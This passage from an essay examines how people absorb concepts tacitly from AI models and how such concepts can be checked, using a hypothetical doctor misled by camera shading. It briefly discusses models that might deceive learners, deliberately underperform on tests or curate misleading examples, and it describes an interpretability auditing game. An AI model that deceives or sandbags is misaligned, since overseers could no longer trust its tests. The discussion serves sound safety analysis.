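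A model used in this way affects the world only through people, so it can do little harm by itself as long as they can examine what they learn from it before using it. But someone who practises on the model's answers until their own answers match has acquired its knowledge without examining it, and will do at work much of what the model would have done there.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that it already counts as microscope AI. In one, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to find out how facial features affect those decisions. A person who inspects the network can learn which features sway judges and conclude that those features should not, whereas a trainee judge who practised on the network's predictions would learn to be swayed by them. The chess study by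 Schut and colleagues falls between inspection and practice, because the researchers looked inside AlphaZero to find its concepts but taught the grandmasters only with its moves.

Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and put more hope in using interpretability tools to audit models before release. Sharkey and colleagues add that most scientists cannot yet use the microscope method, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject under study. Most people would therefore learn what a model knows second-hand, and the easiest lesson to prepare for them is a set of examples with the model's answers.

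### A doctor and two cameras

Suppose a network learns to detect an eye disease from 1,000 photographs. Half come from a hospital, where 80 per cent of the patients have the disease, and half from a screening van, where 20 per cent do. The hospital's camera leaves faint shading at the edge of every picture, and the network's answers depend on that shading alone. A doctor who studies the photographs alongside the network's answers comes to feel that some eyes look diseased, without ever noticing the shading.

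| Camera | Photographs | Patients with the disease | Doctor says "diseased" | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Screening van | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |

The doctor is right 80 per cent of the time but knows nothing about the disease. If the hospital buys the same camera as the van, the doctor will call every patient healthy. A real network would probably combine the camera's shading with genuine signs of disease, which would make the fault harder to see. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives the standard example of this kind of confounding, a fertiliser trial in which the treated plants grow in one soil and the untreated plants in another, so that nobody can separate the two effects.

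The doctor might check the concept she has learned by predicting which photographs it applies to, putting it into words, finding the cases where it fails, or noticing what else she learned along with it. People who have learned a concept tacitly do some of these checks well and others poorly.

### Predicting which cases the concept covers

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose prediction as a test of understanding. They treat a model concept as a function *f* that gives a value *c* for each input *x* to the model, or for each input together with the model's output *y*:

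*c* = *f*(*x*, *y*)

The concept might be familiar, such as whether the model will refuse a request, or foreign, such as whether a certain unit in the network becomes active. After a lesson, a person predicts the concept's value, *c*, for new cases and is scored against the true values. If the true values are unavailable, Kim and colleagues would measure success at a task that uses the concept, for example by a chess player's rating.

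The test works for concepts that have no name and gives a score that researchers can compare between lessons. Tacit learners also do better on it than on other tests. Reber's students took a version of it in 1967 when they classified new letter strings, and native speakers would score close to 100 per cent on the grammar of their own language.

The doctor would also score 100 per cent, because she and the network both respond to the shading and so give the same answer on every photograph. She has learned the network's concept perfectly, but that concept is about cameras rather than disease. The test can reveal the fault only if somebody also compares the network's answers with the patients' actual health, in a place where shading and disease are not correlated.

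Matching answers may also hide different ways of reaching them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the network. The distinction applies equally well to learners. Someone who has memorised letter pairs and someone who has worked out the grammar agree about most strings, and differ only on those designed to separate them, such as MVXV.

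### Teaching that improves performance

Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, set a standard for machine knowledge in 1988 that also depends on what people can do. In his scheme, weak machine learning means that a system improves with data. Strong machine learning means that it also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning means that people who receive this knowledge then do better at the task than people who studied the examples by themselves. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, give the measure:

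benefit = average score after studying the machine's explanation − average score after studying examples alone

Machine-learned rules meet the standard if people who study them along with examples do better on new cases than people who study only the examples. Muggleton and colleagues first met this standard in 2018. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people who studied explanations of machine-learned rules as well as examples improved their strategies. But *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), by Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, reports that people did significantly worse in simple two-person games when given an explanation that was too complex than when they learned by themselves.

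The 2025 trial tested whether explanations written by language models helped people learn to find faults by choosing the most informative test, usually the one that splits the possible locations most evenly. A program learned the strategy, and language models turned it into plain English. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, rated these explanations above handwritten ones from earlier studies. Of 144 people, 40 studied without explanations, 62 studied with the language models' explanations, and 42 studied with short ones by experts. They then solved 15 problems involving electrical circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through an ordered list.

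The groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem. A comparison of 40 people with 62 would fail to detect a gap of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, so the explanations may have helped a little. The experts' explanations seemed to help people who had done well on their first problem, but that analysis was exploratory and divided only 56 people among three groups. The high ratings still did not show how much people learned, which is a good reason to measure learning directly. King recommends Michie's standard for judging AI systems that do science, and would ask whether scientists can use a discovery to make correct predictions or solve problems they could not solve before.

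The doctor meets this standard too. If she was guessing before the lesson, she went from 50 to 80 per cent correct, and she would do as well on new photographs from the same two places. Michie's standard measures whether people have gained useful knowledge. It can detect a hidden fault only if the new cases come from a place where the fault matters.

### Putting the concept into words

If the doctor said she was looking for shading at the edge of the picture, any colleague could point out the mistake. Tacit learners can usually state part of what they know, as the teach-aloud experiments showed. But when they cannot find the real basis of a judgement, they may offer a plausible one instead. The doctor would probably mention blood vessels, and her answer would reassure everybody. An outsider may be better at finding the real basis, as Biederman and Shiffrar were with the chick sexers.

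Kim and colleagues suggest that a language model could act as a tutor. It would work out what the learner already understands, set quizzes, answer questions, and write a final summary that people could check and share. They acknowledge that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and compare them with native speakers who cannot teach the rules of their own language. The teacher and the learner could then both be unable to state the concept. Kim and colleagues also say that conversation with a model is less suitable for high-stakes safety work, because a deceptive model could mislead the learner. A tutor lacks the main protection of Olah's microscope, which is that people look inside the model instead of relying on what it tells them.

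Some concepts that AI models learn may not correspond to any existing word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for them. They added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word made the model keep its answers to a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, which people could explore by using the word in their requests.

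They also argue that a new word guards against wishful thinking. Researchers once found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name suggests that the network's concept of sentiment matches the human one. A made-up name would remind researchers that they still have to check this.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if ordinary language can already describe anything people are able to understand, because long descriptions are too clumsy for conversation. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time and could not form a word like "courthouse". They accept that having a name for a concept is not the same as understanding it.

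A name would still help the doctor's colleagues investigate a concept that she cannot explain. If she called the look of these eyes "velm" instead of "diseased", she would be claiming less. She could also label each record "velm" or "not velm", and a clerk who didn't know what the word meant could count the records and find that every velm photograph came from the hospital's camera.

An explanation that people can understand may not always exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's behaviour but that people could never understand. They propose a principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. They offer no arguments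 for either form, and invite others to make the idea precise and prove or refute it. Olah expected networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks approached human ability, and beyond that point to stay crisp but become "quite alien". Hubinger thought that people might still understand these concepts with help from AI systems.

Even if the optimists are right, a tacit learner may not know the explanation. Doctors can read Yamashita and colleagues' formula for telling men's eyes from women's but cannot apply it just by looking, whereas a tacit learner can apply a concept without knowing the formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide a model's concepts into those people understand, those they could come to understand, and those they never could. A concept that people use well but cannot describe does not fit neatly into any of the three.

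### Finding where it fails

All 200 of the doctor's mistakes involve either a healthy patient at the hospital or a diseased patient in the van. Sorting the mistakes by camera would reveal the pattern at once. Photographing the same patients with both cameras would be a better test, because any change in her answers would have to come from the camera. Neither test requires the doctor to understand her own judgement. But somebody has to suspect the camera first, and the two places also differ in staff, lighting and the age of their patients.

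Learners are unlikely to suspect where their own tacit knowledge fails. Perruchet and Pacteau discovered that people tended to miss misplaced letter pairs. They could write strings to expose this weakness because they knew the grammar. People's confidence is not a reliable guide to their weak spots either.

A written description makes the search easier because it suggests what to vary. Someone who reads "shading at the edge of the picture" will think of the camera. *Glyph* (2026) describes a system that extracts concepts from medical data, including some from radiology reports that are associated with future disease. An automated method wrote an interpretation of each of these concepts, and the researchers counted a concept as interpretable if its interpretation could tell cases apart with at least 75 per cent accuracy. By this measure, 88.6 per cent of the concepts from radiology reports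 were interpretable. When the researchers tested the interpretations at two other sites, 76.6 per cent held up at one and 86.7 per cent at the other.

The researchers had expected high rates because the reports already describe the findings in words, but nearly a quarter of the interpretations failed at one of the sites. A stated concept can still be unsound, but if a written interpretation fails at a new hospital, researchers can examine the wording and the cases to work out what went wrong. They have only the doctor's answers to go on if she fails there.

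### Noticing what else came with it

The evidence is most discouraging on whether learners notice faults they have absorbed along with a useful skill. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who made more of the same mistakes as the AI system also thought more highly of it.

Finding the fault may not remove it. Students in the experiments by Fu and colleagues often produced pieces of a practised sequence while trying to avoid it. The doctor might likewise keep seeing disease in shaded pictures for some time after learning about the camera, although she would have a strong reason to try to stop.

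In an essay quoted in Hubinger's post, Olah compared neural networks to telescopes. He wrote that people look through a good telescope without noticing it, but that a scratch on the lens is highly visible, and that flaws stand out when someone has a better telescope for comparison. The shading is like a scratch that the doctor cannot see, because it appears in every picture from the hospital and so looks like part of the disease. Comparison with a second network that had learned from photographs taken with many cameras could still expose it, because the two networks would disagree about the patients whom the doctor gets wrong.

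A concept learned from a model is easier to check than one learned from a human expert, because researchers can still run the model on millions of altered photographs or look inside it. Olah's team practised looking inside a network in an "auditing game". One researcher secretly changed a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle, and a colleague had to find the change using interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Sharkey and colleagues think such tools could help find cases where a model relies on a misleading correlation, but point out that a person may still have to judge which features ought to matter. An audit would also cover only the model's version of the concept, and the doctor may have learned only part of it or added something of her own.

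### Whether a good record is enough

Someone can predict a concept perfectly and do better at the task because of it without ever having examined it. Hewitt and colleagues similarly object to judging models only by their behaviour, which they think reveals too little to predict how a model will behave in future. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives answers without reasons to an oracle. People can believe its answers because it has been right before or because they know how it was trained, but not for reasons drawn from the subject itself.

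The reply is that a record of results is a real check, and often the only one available. Hatcheries judged their chick sexers by their results. The doctor's fault would also be discovered quickly if she moved to a clinic that used the hospital's camera but where only 5 per cent of patients had the disease. She would diagnose it in every patient, and 19 out of 20 follow-up examinations would prove her wrong.

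How well a record protects people depends on how often the fault matters. If a concept fails on one case in a thousand, the probability of no failure in *n* cases is 0.999ⁿ, which is 61 per cent for 500 cases and 5 per cent for 3,000. A sexer who handles a million birds a year would meet the failure about a thousand times in that year. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year would probably go years without meeting it, and someone who makes a decision only once cannot build a record. More cases of the same kind don't help with a fault like the camera's. King notes that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic bias, and that agreement between methods with different weaknesses is stronger evidence.

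Deception is a more serious problem for models than for people who have learned from them. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a model's answers alone may not reveal every dangerous behaviour, partly because a model could deliberately do badly on a test. A doctor who has learned a visual cue from a model has no plan to hide it, and will use it the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Tests that include the relevant cases should therefore reveal her mistakes. But if a deceptive model had chosen her practice photographs, it could have left out any that would have made her suspicious.

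### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematics offers a way to accept knowledge from a model without examining the idea behind it. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported both proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, and another computer scientist, Lance Fortnow, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP*. The statement concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both add up a vast number of products, but half of the products in the determinant have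 minus signs. The signs allow a shortcut for computing the determinant. The proofs establish that, for ordinary numbers, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Aaronson reports that both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. The check works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and even if no one can say why the argument works. People still have to read some definitions to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but this is far easier than following the whole argument.

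Such a program cannot check the doctor's concept, because no axioms imply "this eye is diseased." King writes that scientific claims by machines must be either tested against nature or formally proved, and testing against nature is slower and usually covers only the cases people have tried. In Michie's terms, though, the doctor's lesson is better than the proof, because it improves her performance. A mathematician could accept the proof on Lean's authority and be no better at proving anything else.

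Tacit learning and proof checking can also work together. Mathematicians who study many AI-written proofs may develop a feeling for which approaches are likely to succeed, much as grandmasters may have acquired some of AlphaZero's move preferences. Some of these hunches will be wrong, and the mathematicians may be unable to say where they came from. But a wrong hunch will mostly just waste time, because the proof checker Lean will reject any faulty proof it leads to.
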